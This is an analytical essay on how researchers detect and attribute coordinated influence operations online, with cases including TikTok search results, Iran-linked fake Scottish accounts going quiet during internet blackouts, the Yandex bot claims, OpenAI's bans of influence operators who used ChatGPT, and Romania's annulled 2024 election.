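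TikTok then restricted the tool the Network Contagion Research Institute had used. A company spokesperson quoted in the Daily Herald said people had "misused" it to draw inaccurate conclusions. The institute complained that nobody could now replicate its findings. A company might restrict such a tool whether the criticism was right or wrong, so we can infer little about the algorithm from the decision.

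### What new accounts found

*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method, which researchers from the institute and Rutgers University tried. They created 24 accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all for supposed 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024, they searched for "Uyghur," "Xinjiang," "Tibet" and "Tiananmen" and classified up to 300 videos per search. This removed differences in the searchers' age and location, but not in the age and location of the people who made the videos.

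TikTok returned the smallest share of videos critical of the Chinese government for all four search terms. For "Uyghur," 11 percent of its results were critical, compared with 84 percent on Instagram and 19 percent on YouTube. But 60 percent of TikTok's results for that term were irrelevant, which could mean that TikTok was suppressing critical videos or that it had fewer relevant ones.

The researchers then asked whether engagement could explain the results. On TikTok, critical videos averaged about four times as many likes as favorable ones, yet the searches returned three times as many favorable videos. Finkelstein and colleagues took this mismatch as strong evidence of suppression. The last column below, calculated from their figures, compares the size of the mismatch on the three platforms.

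| Platform | Favorable videos for each critical one | Average likes on favorable videos ÷ average likes on critical ones | Mismatch (second column ÷ third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.98 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Instagram | 0.50 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| YouTube | 1.05 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

If engagement alone should produce a mismatch of 1, then Instagram and YouTube also favored the Chinese government. Finkelstein and colleagues consider this possible, but it seems more likely that the standard of 1 is wrong. The likes on each video don't determine how many videos exist. If TikTok users had made few critical videos, a search could return only a few, however popular each one was. TikTok's mismatch is still three to five times as large as the others, and suppression is one possible explanation.

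A survey of 1,214 Americans in the same study found that heavier TikTok users rated China's human rights record more favorably, even after adjusting for age, politics and use of other platforms. The survey can't show whether TikTok changed their views. Heavier Facebook users also gave China higher ratings, which Chinese ownership can't explain.

Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of Chinese interference in TikTok. When TikTok challenged a US law that threatened to ban it, its lawyer told the court that US officials feared future Chinese control and "don't claim anything has happened yet," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript TikTok Inc v Merrick Garland Oral Arguments*. The Guardian reported more direct evidence of intent in 2019: TikTok had instructed its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square. That report shows that someone at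 the company once wanted to suppress such videos, but it doesn't establish what the search algorithm was doing five years later.

### What code, logs and randomization would settle

Code can reveal an explicit rule, such as a bonus for one person's account. X published its source code a few months before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but published code can omit the current weights and the model that makes the predictions. Platforms can also change their algorithms without telling anyone. For the dispute about Musk, the most useful record would be a dated history of every change to the ranking, including who requested it and why. If a complete history showed no relevant change in July 2024, the news would be a much better explanation of the break.

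An investigator could use logs to separate what users posted from what the platform chose to show. For each search on TikTok, the investigator would need the full list of matching videos, including any that moderators had removed, with each video's score and position. If the list for "Uyghur" contained 5,000 critical videos with high predicted engagement and the algorithm ranked most of them below irrelevant ones, a shortage of critical videos could not explain why so few appeared near the top. If the list contained only 40, TikTok's search results would look much less suspicious.

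A platform can measure what a particular ranking rule does by running a randomized experiment. TikTok could rank search results by predicted engagement alone for a random 1 percent of users and leave the rest unchanged. If critical videos rose from 11 to 40 percent of the results for that group, some other part of the ranking must have been reducing their share. The platform could survey both groups later to see whether the difference affected their opinions.

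Even a perfect experiment would not reveal why someone wrote the rule. A filter against graphic violence might hide many videos about Tiananmen Square even if its designers had no political aim. Internal messages could show what the people who wrote a rule wanted, and so could their reaction to its drawbacks. If a test showed that a rule favoring one party's posts was driving users away, and the owner kept it anyway, engagement could not be the reason.

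## What happens when the suspected optimizer is cut off or opposed

Outsiders can rarely read the internal messages that would show what a platform's owner or a consultancy wants. They can sometimes find out by opposing the suspect and seeing how it reacts, or by watching what stops when it can no longer act.

### The test for the controlled variable

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American scientist William Powers argued that people act to keep what they perceive close to what they want. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps turning the wheel left and right, which looks aimless until we notice that the car stays in its lane. The car's position is a controlled variable, meaning a quantity that someone holds near a chosen value by counteracting whatever would change it. Powers called this approach perceptual control theory, and it comes with a test:

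1. Guess which quantity the person is holding steady.
2. Disturb it, and work out how far it would move if nothing resisted.
3. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If the two match, the guess is wrong.
4. If it moves much less, check that the person's actions are cancelling the disturbance and that the person can perceive the quantity. Blocking their view of it should end the resistance.

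The psychologist Richard Marken turned the test into a computer demonstration. A person uses a mouse to steer one of several shapes around a screen, in any pattern they like. The mouse moves all the shapes, and the computer also pushes each one in its own random way. The person cancels the pushes on the shape they are steering but not those on the other shapes. The program can therefore identify the steered shape by finding the one whose pushes have the least effect on where it goes.

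Suppose #FreezeFares has settled at about 6,000 posts a day, and the platform suspects that the consultancy has promised its client to keep the displayed count there. For a week, the platform leaves 1,500 randomly chosen posts a day out of the count. If nothing resisted, the count would fall to 4,500, but it falls only to 5,850:

share cancelled = 1 − actual change ÷ expected change = 1 − 150 ÷ 1,500 = 0.9

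Something has made up 90 percent of the loss. It could still be commuters who post more when their protest seems to be fading, so the next week the platform adds 1,500 to the count instead. The count should rise to 7,500, but it reaches only 6,150. Commuters have little reason to post less because their protest is going well, whereas a consultancy that has already met its target can save money by easing off. (A consultancy that wanted the largest possible count would not ease off, so a full rise to 7,500 would not clear it.)

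The consultancy might care about the hashtag's trending rank rather than its post count. To test this, the platform could promote rival hashtags so that #FreezeFares drops from fifth place to twelfth with the same number of posts. If the number of posts then increased, the consultancy would more likely be targeting rank than count. Finally, the platform could show the suspect accounts a count frozen at 6,000 while leaving 1,500 posts out of the count everyone else sees. If the public count now fell all the way to 4,500, the suspect accounts had probably been keeping it from falling.

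### Friedman's thermostat

The better a controller works, the less we can learn about it from correlations. The economist Milton Friedman illustrated this by comparing a central bank that keeps prices stable to a thermostat. The furnace burns more oil on cold days, so the house stays at 20 degrees. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat would find no correlation between oil use and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house. They would also find that the furnace burns most when it is coldest outside, and might conclude that burning oil makes it colder outside.

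A consultancy that tops up #FreezeFares to 6,000 posts a day would produce the same puzzle:

| Day | Commuters' posts | Consultancy's posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Tuesday | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Wednesday | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Thursday | 2,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Friday | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The consultancy wrote 37 percent of the week's posts, but the daily total stayed the same however much it posted, because it made up each day's shortfall in full. If it had made up only 90 percent of each shortfall, the total would have been lowest on Thursday, when it posted most, and an analyst could have concluded that its posts were discouraging other people from posting.

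A lack of correlation between a suspect's activity and the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the suspect has no influence. Comparing the two middle columns is more revealing, because the consultancy's posts rise whenever the commuters' posts fall. But an analyst can compare them only after identifying the consultancy's accounts. Stopping the consultancy from posting on Thursday would show its influence most directly, because the total would drop to 2,500.

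### What cutting a channel adds

The price of bread resists disturbances without anyone secretly controlling it, and public opinion can too. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien described how support for more government spending tends to fall after spending rises. If a platform disturbs the count of #FreezeFares posts and the count recovers, the reason may just be that commuters are persistent.

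We can tell these explanations apart by cutting off one suspect. If the consultancy's office loses its internet connection, its accounts should stop and the count should fall to whatever the commuters produce. If the commuters were producing the whole count, an outage in one office would make no difference. The price of bread doesn't depend on any one baker, so if one closes, the price will still return to about £2.

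Researchers can hardly ever arrange an outage that cuts off a suspected optimizer, but wars and governments sometimes cause one. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one thing much as an experimenter might, though it usually changes other things too.

### Scottish accounts and Iranian blackouts

*What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) attributed to Iran more than 80 X accounts that posed as British users and promoted Scottish independence. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and Iran began restricting internet access the same day. The UK Defence Journal, a news site, reported that dozens of the accounts had abruptly stopped posting.

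The site also followed a sample of its own, and Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, published much larger figures. In January 2026, Iran shut down its internet again during mass protests, and accounts posing as Scots again fell silent. The groups that tracked the accounts reported the following:

| Who tracked them | Accounts | Picked before the blackout? | How many went silent |
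|---|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Journal, using Linvill and Warren's list, June 2025 | More than 80 on the list | Yes, by September 2024 | "Dozens," three of them named |
| UK Defence Journal's own sample, June 2025 | "A handful" | Unclear | All |
| Cyabra, June 2025 | About 1,300 | Unclear, because it collected data in May and June | "Hundreds," or all |
| UK Defence Journal, January 2026 | Two named, no total given | Yes for at least one | Both |

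The accounts on the 2024 list are the best evidence from June, because nobody could have chosen them for going silent nine months later. But the UK Defence Journal didn't say how many of the 80 were still active just before the attack, or how many kept posting. Its own sample is harder to judge, because *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* lists groups of accounts falling silent together among the signs the Journal used to spot fakes. If the Journal used that sign to choose the sample, the silence of every account in it would prove little.

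Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran's Influence Operation* says that 26 percent of the profiles discussing Scottish independence were fake, and that hundreds went dark for 16 days. The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK that went dark* says that the company examined 5,083 accounts, and that all of the roughly 1,300 fake ones vanished. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, wrote only that "a number of" them had stopped.

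The difference matters because the fake accounts had written just over 3,000 posts in six weeks, or about 2.3 each. If they posted at random times at that rate, about 40% of them (more than 500) would be silent during any given 16 days. It would be extremely unlikely for all 1,300 to stop at once by chance, but hundreds of silent accounts would be expected, unless the accounts had also been posting a lot about other subjects.

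The June internet shutdown and the accounts' silence also matched less closely than they first appeared to. Internet Society records show that Iran's traffic fell to about a quarter of normal on June 13 and didn't approach zero until June 18. Full service returned on June 25, but a 16-day silence would have lasted until about June 29. The partial restrictions may have been enough to cut off the accounts, or the operators may have had other priorities while their country was under attack.

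### The skeptics, and two more blackouts

*Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns* (Schneier, 2025), a short post on a security expert's blog, drew several objections from readers. One pointed out that this was a single event, and another asked whether accounts involved in other controversies had also stopped posting. Another objection was that the Revolutionary Guard, the powerful branch of Iran's armed forces that Linvill and Warren suspected, would be among the last to lose its connection.

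The shutdown of January 8, 2026, helps answer the first objection. The UK Defence Journal had already published its suspicions about an account called "Fiona," based partly on the account's silence in June, so the January shutdown was a fresh test of them. "Fiona" stopped posting again, and so did an account called "Jake," whose last message was dated January 8. The Jerusalem Post reported Cyabra's finding that the same accounts had gone silent both times.

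The newspaper also found that X had suspended "Fiona" by the following Tuesday, after which the account's silence was no longer evidence about Iran's internet. Kington (2026), in *Hands full at home, Iran is seen slowing cyber attacks on UK*, raises the possibility that the Iranian authorities were busy crushing protests. This explanation would still link the accounts to Iran, but their operators would have stopped posting because they had other work, even if their connection was fine.

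Nobody appears to have published the comparison that the second reader wanted. An analyst could have taken several hundred ordinary independence supporters who posted about as often as "Fiona" and counted how many also went quiet. FDD (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, found that a different network, which defended Iran's government, also became much less active after January 8. This supports the idea that the shutdown could silence covert accounts, but it doesn't show how many real Scots went quiet too.

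The objection about the Revolutionary Guard has some merit, because Iran did not cut everyone off. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) followed 97 verified accounts based in Iran, and 64 of them kept posting during the January shutdown. The accounts came from a website that tracks people who stay online during shutdowns, so the rate is not typical of government supporters. It does show that the state could keep selected users connected. Tuquero (2026) reports that in March the government's spokesperson said it would provide access to "those who can carry our voice further."

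An even longer shutdown began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Connectivity fell to about 4 percent of normal, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), and Cloudflare (2026) could not confirm a partial recovery until late May. This time, accounts posing as Scots kept posting. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, described at least 62 accounts that they tied to the Revolutionary Guard, some of which claimed to be Scottish, English or Irish. The Jerusalem Post reported that accounts in this network were posting Iranian propaganda about the war within 24 hours of the first strikes.

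An investigator who looked only for accounts that went silent would have cleared these. If their operators were in Iran, they must have had a connection that most Iranians lacked. ASL19 found that many more kinds of account stayed active in this shutdown than in January's, so the state may have added people running covert accounts to its list of approved users. An operator that had lost its connection twice would have had good reason to arrange this, and we would expect an optimizer to adapt in this way, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

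### What the silence can establish

The accounts' silence during the national blackout is evidence of where people ran them, and X's location data later supported it. The silence is much weaker evidence of whether those people worked together, because a blackout would silence two Iranians who had never met as surely as two colleagues in the same office. Cyabra's chief executive was therefore wrong to call the silence and the later drop in activity "definitive indicators of centralized command and control."

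The accounts' later posts are better evidence of that. When they returned in June 2025, they praised Iran's strength against the West, and "Fiona" went back to Scottish independence within days. In 2026, the supposedly Scottish accounts changed subject at about the same time as accounts posing as Irish people and as Latina women in Texas and California. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) cites Murray as saying that the accounts were posting the same footage and hashtags. A blackout cannot explain why they changed subject together and shared material. The change of subject also suggests that their operators had a goal that real supporters of Scottish independence did not share.

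### The Yandex claims

Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between October 7 and 11, 2026. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, Britain's Reform UK party and the far-right German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Six of these posts drew a total of 6.3 million views, and Ukraine's president repeated the claim. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent support for the claim came from people saying that social media felt more pleasant.

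The claim also came with a genuine chart from the internet company Cloudflare, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. But most of that traffic came from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits web pages so its search engine can list them. Cloudflare calls such programs "verified bots." Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that they are unrelated to social bots, which imitate people on social media and which Cloudflare can hardly measure. One popular version of the chart had Reform UK's logo beside it, although it contained no data about the party.

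*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked the posts themselves. Accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday, October 11, down 4 percent from 42,040 a week earlier. By comparison, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent during the previous 11 weeks. The number of active accounts fell from 1,037 to 1,022, and none of the communities in the viral claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

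Graphika found clearer declines in Russian-speaking communities. This makes its AfD result more convincing, because it suggests that the method could have detected a large drop if there had been one.

Nobody would notice a small drop among such large weekly changes. If Russia had been running 30 of the 1,037 accounts, each posting about as often as the others, and all 30 had stopped, the total would have fallen by only about 3 percent. Following accounts that researchers have already linked to Russia is more informative. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, did this and found that Russia-linked networks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

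These findings count against the claim that the strikes silenced Russian accounts, but they don't rule out Russian accounts among AfD supporters. Iran had cut off nearly its whole population, whereas the strikes on Yandex damaged one company, so an operator who didn't depend on it could have carried on as before.

### Designing a better test

The Scottish accounts show why investigators should name suspects before an outage. The network Linvill and Warren identified produced at least 4 percent of all discussion of Scottish independence on X in early 2024, the UK Defence Journal reported. If it had vanished overnight, total discussion would have dropped by about as much as the AfD total did in an ordinary week. The silence stood out only because people were already watching particular accounts. Anyone who starts looking after an outage can search thousands of accounts and find some that happened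 to stop that day.

Suppose an investigator publishes a list of 40 suspect accounts today, along with 400 comparison accounts that discuss the same subject and post equally often. In earlier months, about 3 percent of each group was silent in a typical ten-day period. When the suspected country next loses its internet for ten days, 36 of the 40 suspect accounts (90 percent) and 12 of the 400 comparison accounts (3 percent) stop posting. The comparison group's rate hasn't changed, so a holiday or a fault at X doesn't explain the suspects' silence.

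A single account on the list is then about 30 times as likely to go silent if it belongs to a group like the suspects as if it belongs to one like the ordinary users. But the 36 silences are not independent evidence, because they all came from the same outage, so a second outage would add more evidence than a longer list would. Publishing a prediction about when the accounts will return would also help. The UK Defence Journal did this in January, when it said they would probably reappear once Iran was back online.

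The investigator also has to count posts by the accounts in question, since web traffic from the same country can collapse for other reasons. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a web page that tracked the Yandex story, rated the claim "low" and stated in advance what evidence would change that rating. It would have moved the claim to "mixed" if independent posting data showed a drop, to "credible" if researchers tied the drop to the strikes, and to "confirmed" only if platforms connected named operations to Yandex.

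Getting the posts is becoming harder. European law gives researchers a right to some platform data, but Holnburger writes that the process is slow and that platforms often refuse. A ten-day outage may be over long before an application succeeds, so researchers need to be collecting posts before the outage starts.

### Silence is not a measure of influence

Even if a set of accounts went silent for exactly as long as a blackout lasted, that would not show that the accounts had changed anyone's mind. Cyabra credited the fake Scottish profiles with 224 million "potential views," an estimate of how often people could have seen the posts. The Times of Israel reported this as 200 million people reached, which is about 36 times the population of Scotland.

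The New Arab's *UK claims pro-independence Scotland X accounts 'went silent' amid Iran net blackout* (2026) points out that support for independence has been broadly stable for years, with recent polls close to an even split. The accounts may still have had an effect, because opinion could also stay level if they pushed it one way and something else pushed it back, as in Friedman's thermostat. A gap of 16 days is too short to settle this with opinion polls, which typically have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

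Linvill suggested that the operators mainly wanted support for independence to look more widespread than it was. Researchers could use a blackout to help measure whether the fake accounts had this effect, by comparing real users who had often seen their posts with similar users who had not. If the accounts had been making the movement look bigger and drawing people in, the users who had often seen their posts should post less about independence during the blackout and give lower estimates when asked how many Scots support it.

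## From a coordinated group to a named operator

Iran's blackouts helped show where the people running the fake Scottish accounts were, but not who employed them. An investigator has to show that somebody was directing the accounts before naming an operator.

### Acting together without a director

Fans who agree in an open forum to stream a new song at the same hour have no director, and neither does the rail passengers' group that posts at eight every morning. They differ from a troll team in how they decide what to do. Members of a self-organized group suggest ideas, argue about them and ignore the ones they dislike. Accounts in a directed group take instructions from one source and follow them even onto subjects their supposed owners have no reason to care about, as the Scottish personas did in 2026 when they turned to the war in Iran.

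Many movements fall between these two cases. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors, uses the term "participatory disinformation" for false stories that leaders and ordinary believers build together. Before the 2020 US election, Donald Trump told supporters for months that the vote would be rigged, and some of them looked for signs of this at their own polling places. In Arizona, voters who had marked their ballots with Sharpie markers worried that the machines would reject them. Officials explained that the machines could read the ink, but influencers had already spread the story as evidence of fraud. Politicians repeated it, which encouraged other voters to look for more.

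Nobody had to invent the Sharpie story or tell the first voters to post it. An investigator who traces it to its source will find a sincere voter, who may never have been in contact with the influencers and politicians who spread it furthest. Leaders can still steer a movement like this by picking out the stories that work and dropping the ones that don't. Showing that they did would take evidence of how they chose, such as messages among their staff.

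Conversely, people can follow a director without knowing it. Suppose the consultancy behind #FreezeFares pays a marketing agency, which offers 100 influencers £200 each to complain about trains in their own words. The influencers know the agency, the agency knows the consultancy, and only the consultancy knows the client. Each influencer can sincerely deny working for a political campaign. Their posts will also vary more than a troll team's, so a search for similar accounts may miss them. An investigator needs a record from every step of the chain to identify the client.

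### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators use several kinds of evidence to name an operator, and a careful operator can fake all of them.

| Kind | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Internet addresses, website registrations, device settings | The operator rents a server abroad or hides behind a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else |
| Behavioral | Working hours, odd phrases, reused images | The operator schedules posts for another country's office hours or copies a rival's phrases |
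| Contextual | Whose interests the posts serve | The operator promotes a rival's favorite themes |
| Insider | Payment records, internal messages, former employees | Someone forges a leak, or staff exaggerate their work to please a superior |

Evidence is more convincing if the operator didn't expect anyone to see it. Anyone can leave a comment in Russian where investigators will find it, but an operator has little reason to write private work notes in Russian to frame Russia. Faking every kind of evidence consistently is also hard, since one login without a VPN can give away the real location. But several clues that one person planted to frame a rival count as only one piece of evidence.

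US intelligence agencies separate how probable a conclusion is from how good the evidence for it is. Under their standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency concluded that Russia had tried to help Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that conclusion, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

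Companies and universities have no common scale for attribution, so readers have to pay attention to their wording. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes activity that "originated in Russia" and "appeared consistent with" the work of a marketing company. The first phrase identifies a country, while the second means only that the evidence fits a type of organization. "Operated by or on behalf of" names an organization but allows for a contractor.

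### The case against the Revolutionary Guard

Linvill and Warren, of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, used that last phrase about the Revolutionary Guard in their 2024 report on the Scottish personas. They first had to decide which accounts belonged to the network. Each had to meet five criteria:

1. It posted about Scottish independence.
2. It dated from 2021 or later.
3. Its profile did not lead to a real person outside the platform.
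4. It shared several images or other media that originated with the campaign and were common within the network.
5. It fitted into a group of at least four accounts in the network whose timing and posting software were too similar for chance to be a plausible explanation.

Many real, anonymous supporters of independence would meet the first three criteria. The last two are much harder to meet, especially together, because people who happen to post at the same times would rarely also share images that hardly anyone else uses. But the report doesn't say how many ordinary accounts the researchers tested against the fifth criterion, or how they judged what chance could produce. This matters because Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense groups of accounts in almost every dataset they searched.

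Under the first criterion, the researchers would have left out any personas run by the same team that posted only about Gaza. We therefore can't tell from the list how much of the team's work concerned Scotland.

The evidence for Iran's involvement is separate from the five criteria. It begins with three fake news sites that Microsoft had attributed to Iran in August 2024. Linvill and Warren found that another site, notourwar.com, had the same internet address as those three and used the same version of the publishing software WordPress, with the same mix of add-ons.

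On November 16, 2023, notourwar.com published an apparently invented story about American officers at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete, who were disgusted by their work with Israel. Three days later, the supposedly British accounts began posting about it with hashtags that nobody outside the network used. At least 35 of them wrote at least 238 such posts. The only other accounts on X that shared the story commented on it in Persian. On November 20, the story appeared word for word on IUVM Press, which calls itself an independent news agency. In 2020, the US Justice Department had seized ten web domains associated with IUVM, saying they were used by or for the Revolutionary Guard.

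The other direct link is the slogan "Olympics with the taste of blood," which accounts across the network used to attack Israeli athletes in the summer of 2024. It had appeared shortly before on a site affiliated with IUVM Press, and the researchers found it on no other website and only very rarely on social media.

This table ranks the evidence by how strongly it suggests who ran the accounts. The ranking is a judgment, since the report doesn't give one.

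| Evidence | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Souda Bay story | Strong | IUVM Press may have copied the story from a site it did not control |
| The rare phrase | Fairly strong | Two separate teams could have translated the same Persian slogan |
| Shared website address and software | Moderate | It connects the websites to each other, not to the X accounts, and hosting companies often put unrelated sites at one address |
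| Themes that suit Iran | Weak | Many British people criticize Israel or support Scottish independence |
| The five criteria | None on their own | They suggest that the accounts acted together, whoever ran them |
| At least 4 percent of the discussion | None | It measures the size of the campaign |

The case for Iran is stronger than the case for the Revolutionary Guard. Microsoft's findings, the IUVM sites and the later blackouts all point to Iran, but only the IUVM sites point to the Revolutionary Guard. The story and the phrase both depend on those sites, so they are not fully independent of each other. If a different Iranian agency had taken over IUVM after 2020, both would point to the wrong agency.

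The researchers calculated the 4 percent from posts between January and March 2024 that mentioned both Scotland and independence. There were just over 520,000 of these, and the network wrote at least 20,800 of them, or about three a day for each of 80 accounts. An enthusiastic supporter could easily post that often. The network's true share was probably higher, because 39 percent of its posts included an image and many of those had little text to search. Its share was four to five times that of the Scottish National Party's official account, though this compares more than 80 accounts with one.

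### What X's location display added

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based and which country's app store they used. The UK Defence Journal checked the small sample of Scottish accounts it had been following, all of which had gone silent during the June blackout. X listed all of them as connected through Iran's app store, with their traffic routed through VPN servers in the Netherlands. Several associated accounts had the same combination.

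This was valuable evidence because it came from X's own records and the Journal had already published its suspicions. Few people in Scotland would have a phone set to Iran's app store, so the setting is strong evidence of an Iranian connection. It falls slightly short of the "clear proof" the Journal claimed that people were running the accounts from inside Iran, since an Iranian who has moved abroad might keep the same app store. It also doesn't show who employed the operators, and the Journal didn't say whether its sample came from Clemson's list.

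An account that X places inside Iran may be stronger evidence of the state's role. Iran blocks X, so ordinary users there need a VPN, which usually makes them appear to be in another country. Iran International's *X feature exposes Iranian-run pro-Scottish independence accounts* (2025) describes "Jessica," a supposed Scottish activist whom X appeared to place inside Iran. It also reports that X's location display had angered Iranians by drawing attention to "white SIM cards," which give privileged users better access to the internet. If "Jessica" was connecting without a VPN, the authorities had probably given the account's operator special access. The accounts in the Journal's sample used VPNs, so they lack this clue.

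The display was sometimes wrong, and X soon withdrew one part of it, the country where each account was created, which the company's head of product said was wrong for some old accounts. VPNs and travel can also make the displayed location wrong. If X showed the wrong country for 1 percent of 10,000 real independence supporters, 100 of them would look foreign, more than the number of accounts on Clemson's list.

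Some location errors are much more likely than others. Many VPN companies have servers in the Netherlands, so a Dutch location is weak evidence of where an operator is. An Iranian location is stronger evidence, because few people in Britain would choose to appear to be there. This evidence will become less useful over time, because operators can see what X displays about their own accounts, and a new phone registered in Britain would hide the foreign location.

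### What an AI company can see

A social media platform sees what an operator posts, but an AI company may also see the operator's drafts, translations and notes to a superior. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two sets of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and the other from Iran.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unidentified superior. Some were about the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia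 Clark, did not exist.

The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI therefore thought the Russians probably controlled the center, rather than working for it or just watching it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). These details are strong evidence of control, because an outsider would have little reason to draft pay scales. The center's Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for. They produced much of its material themselves, and its output came to more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Reading those articles or interviewing the employees would not have revealed the Russian operators, even if the employees had answered honestly.

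The same internal reports are much worse evidence of what the operation achieved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the operators had taken credit for unrelated events, and warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value." So OpenAI looked for public evidence. The operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had covered one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from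 entering Poland.

The false credit also weakens OpenAI's main clue about which organization was responsible. The operators claimed two activities that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. One was an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators may have belonged to Politology, or they may have been taking credit for a better-known network's work. They also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization, but either employees or envious rivals might do that. OpenAI didn't name an agency or decide whether the same organization was behind both operations.

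The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles across about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial company for a client, but could identify neither. OpenAI could name the country from the language of the prompts and the apparent location of the accounts, but naming a client would probably require a contract or a payment record.

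OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts that began it. The Iranian articles got a 4 because established outlets published them, while the same operators' social media comments got a 2. The Russian operation got OpenAI's first 5, a rating NPR attributes to a political figure's public response.

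The scale doesn't measure persuasion. One politician's reaction can raise a campaign's rating even if no voter changes their mind, and an article that many people read and believe could still rate only a 4. The Polish politician may have been looking for reasons to criticize Ukraine's supporters. The rating is evidence that the story traveled from a fake email in Peru to a politician in Poland, which is an achievement for the operators, but not that it changed anyone's view of Ukraine.

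### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. On December 4, the government published intelligence summaries about the campaign. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated from 2016 but had done little until then. They also described payments of $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) reports that the second round was then two days away and that Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

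If hundreds of old, dormant accounts become active at the same time, that is good evidence of coordination but weak evidence of who was responsible, since commercial sellers will rent such accounts to anyone. The summaries discussed Russian hostility to Romania and said that the campaign resembled the work of a state, but they contained no public evidence, such as a payment or an instruction, that connected the accounts to Russia.

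One comparison with Russia soon came into doubt. The summaries had likened a TikTok campaign by paid influencers to one Russia had run in Ukraine. Later in December, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party had hired an agency, and about 130 influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Many of the comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

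The influencers may not have known which party was paying them, and the party apparently didn't get the result it paid for. Georgescu's real supporters might have taken over the comments on their own, or somebody might have directed accounts to do it. We can't determine which from the payment record, because it covers only the videos. The record also doesn't explain the other payments or the 25,000 accounts, so it weakens one part of the case for Russian direction but doesn't rule out Russian involvement.

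The annulment still stands, and Romania elected a new president, Nicușor Dan, in May 2025. Prosecutors later charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the court's decision. He denies the allegation. The case concerns events after the first round, so a conviction would not establish who ran the TikTok campaign.

In November 2026, the nationalist party AUR published a report attacking the annulment. The president's office replied with a summary of the court's three grounds, which Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, sets out:

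- Opaque use of digital technology and social media algorithms, helped by hidden funding, gave one candidate a substantial advantage in exposure.
- Election advertising without the labels the law requires also gave that candidate a substantial advantage.
- One candidate declared no spending despite extensive exposure, which flagrantly broke the law on campaign finance.

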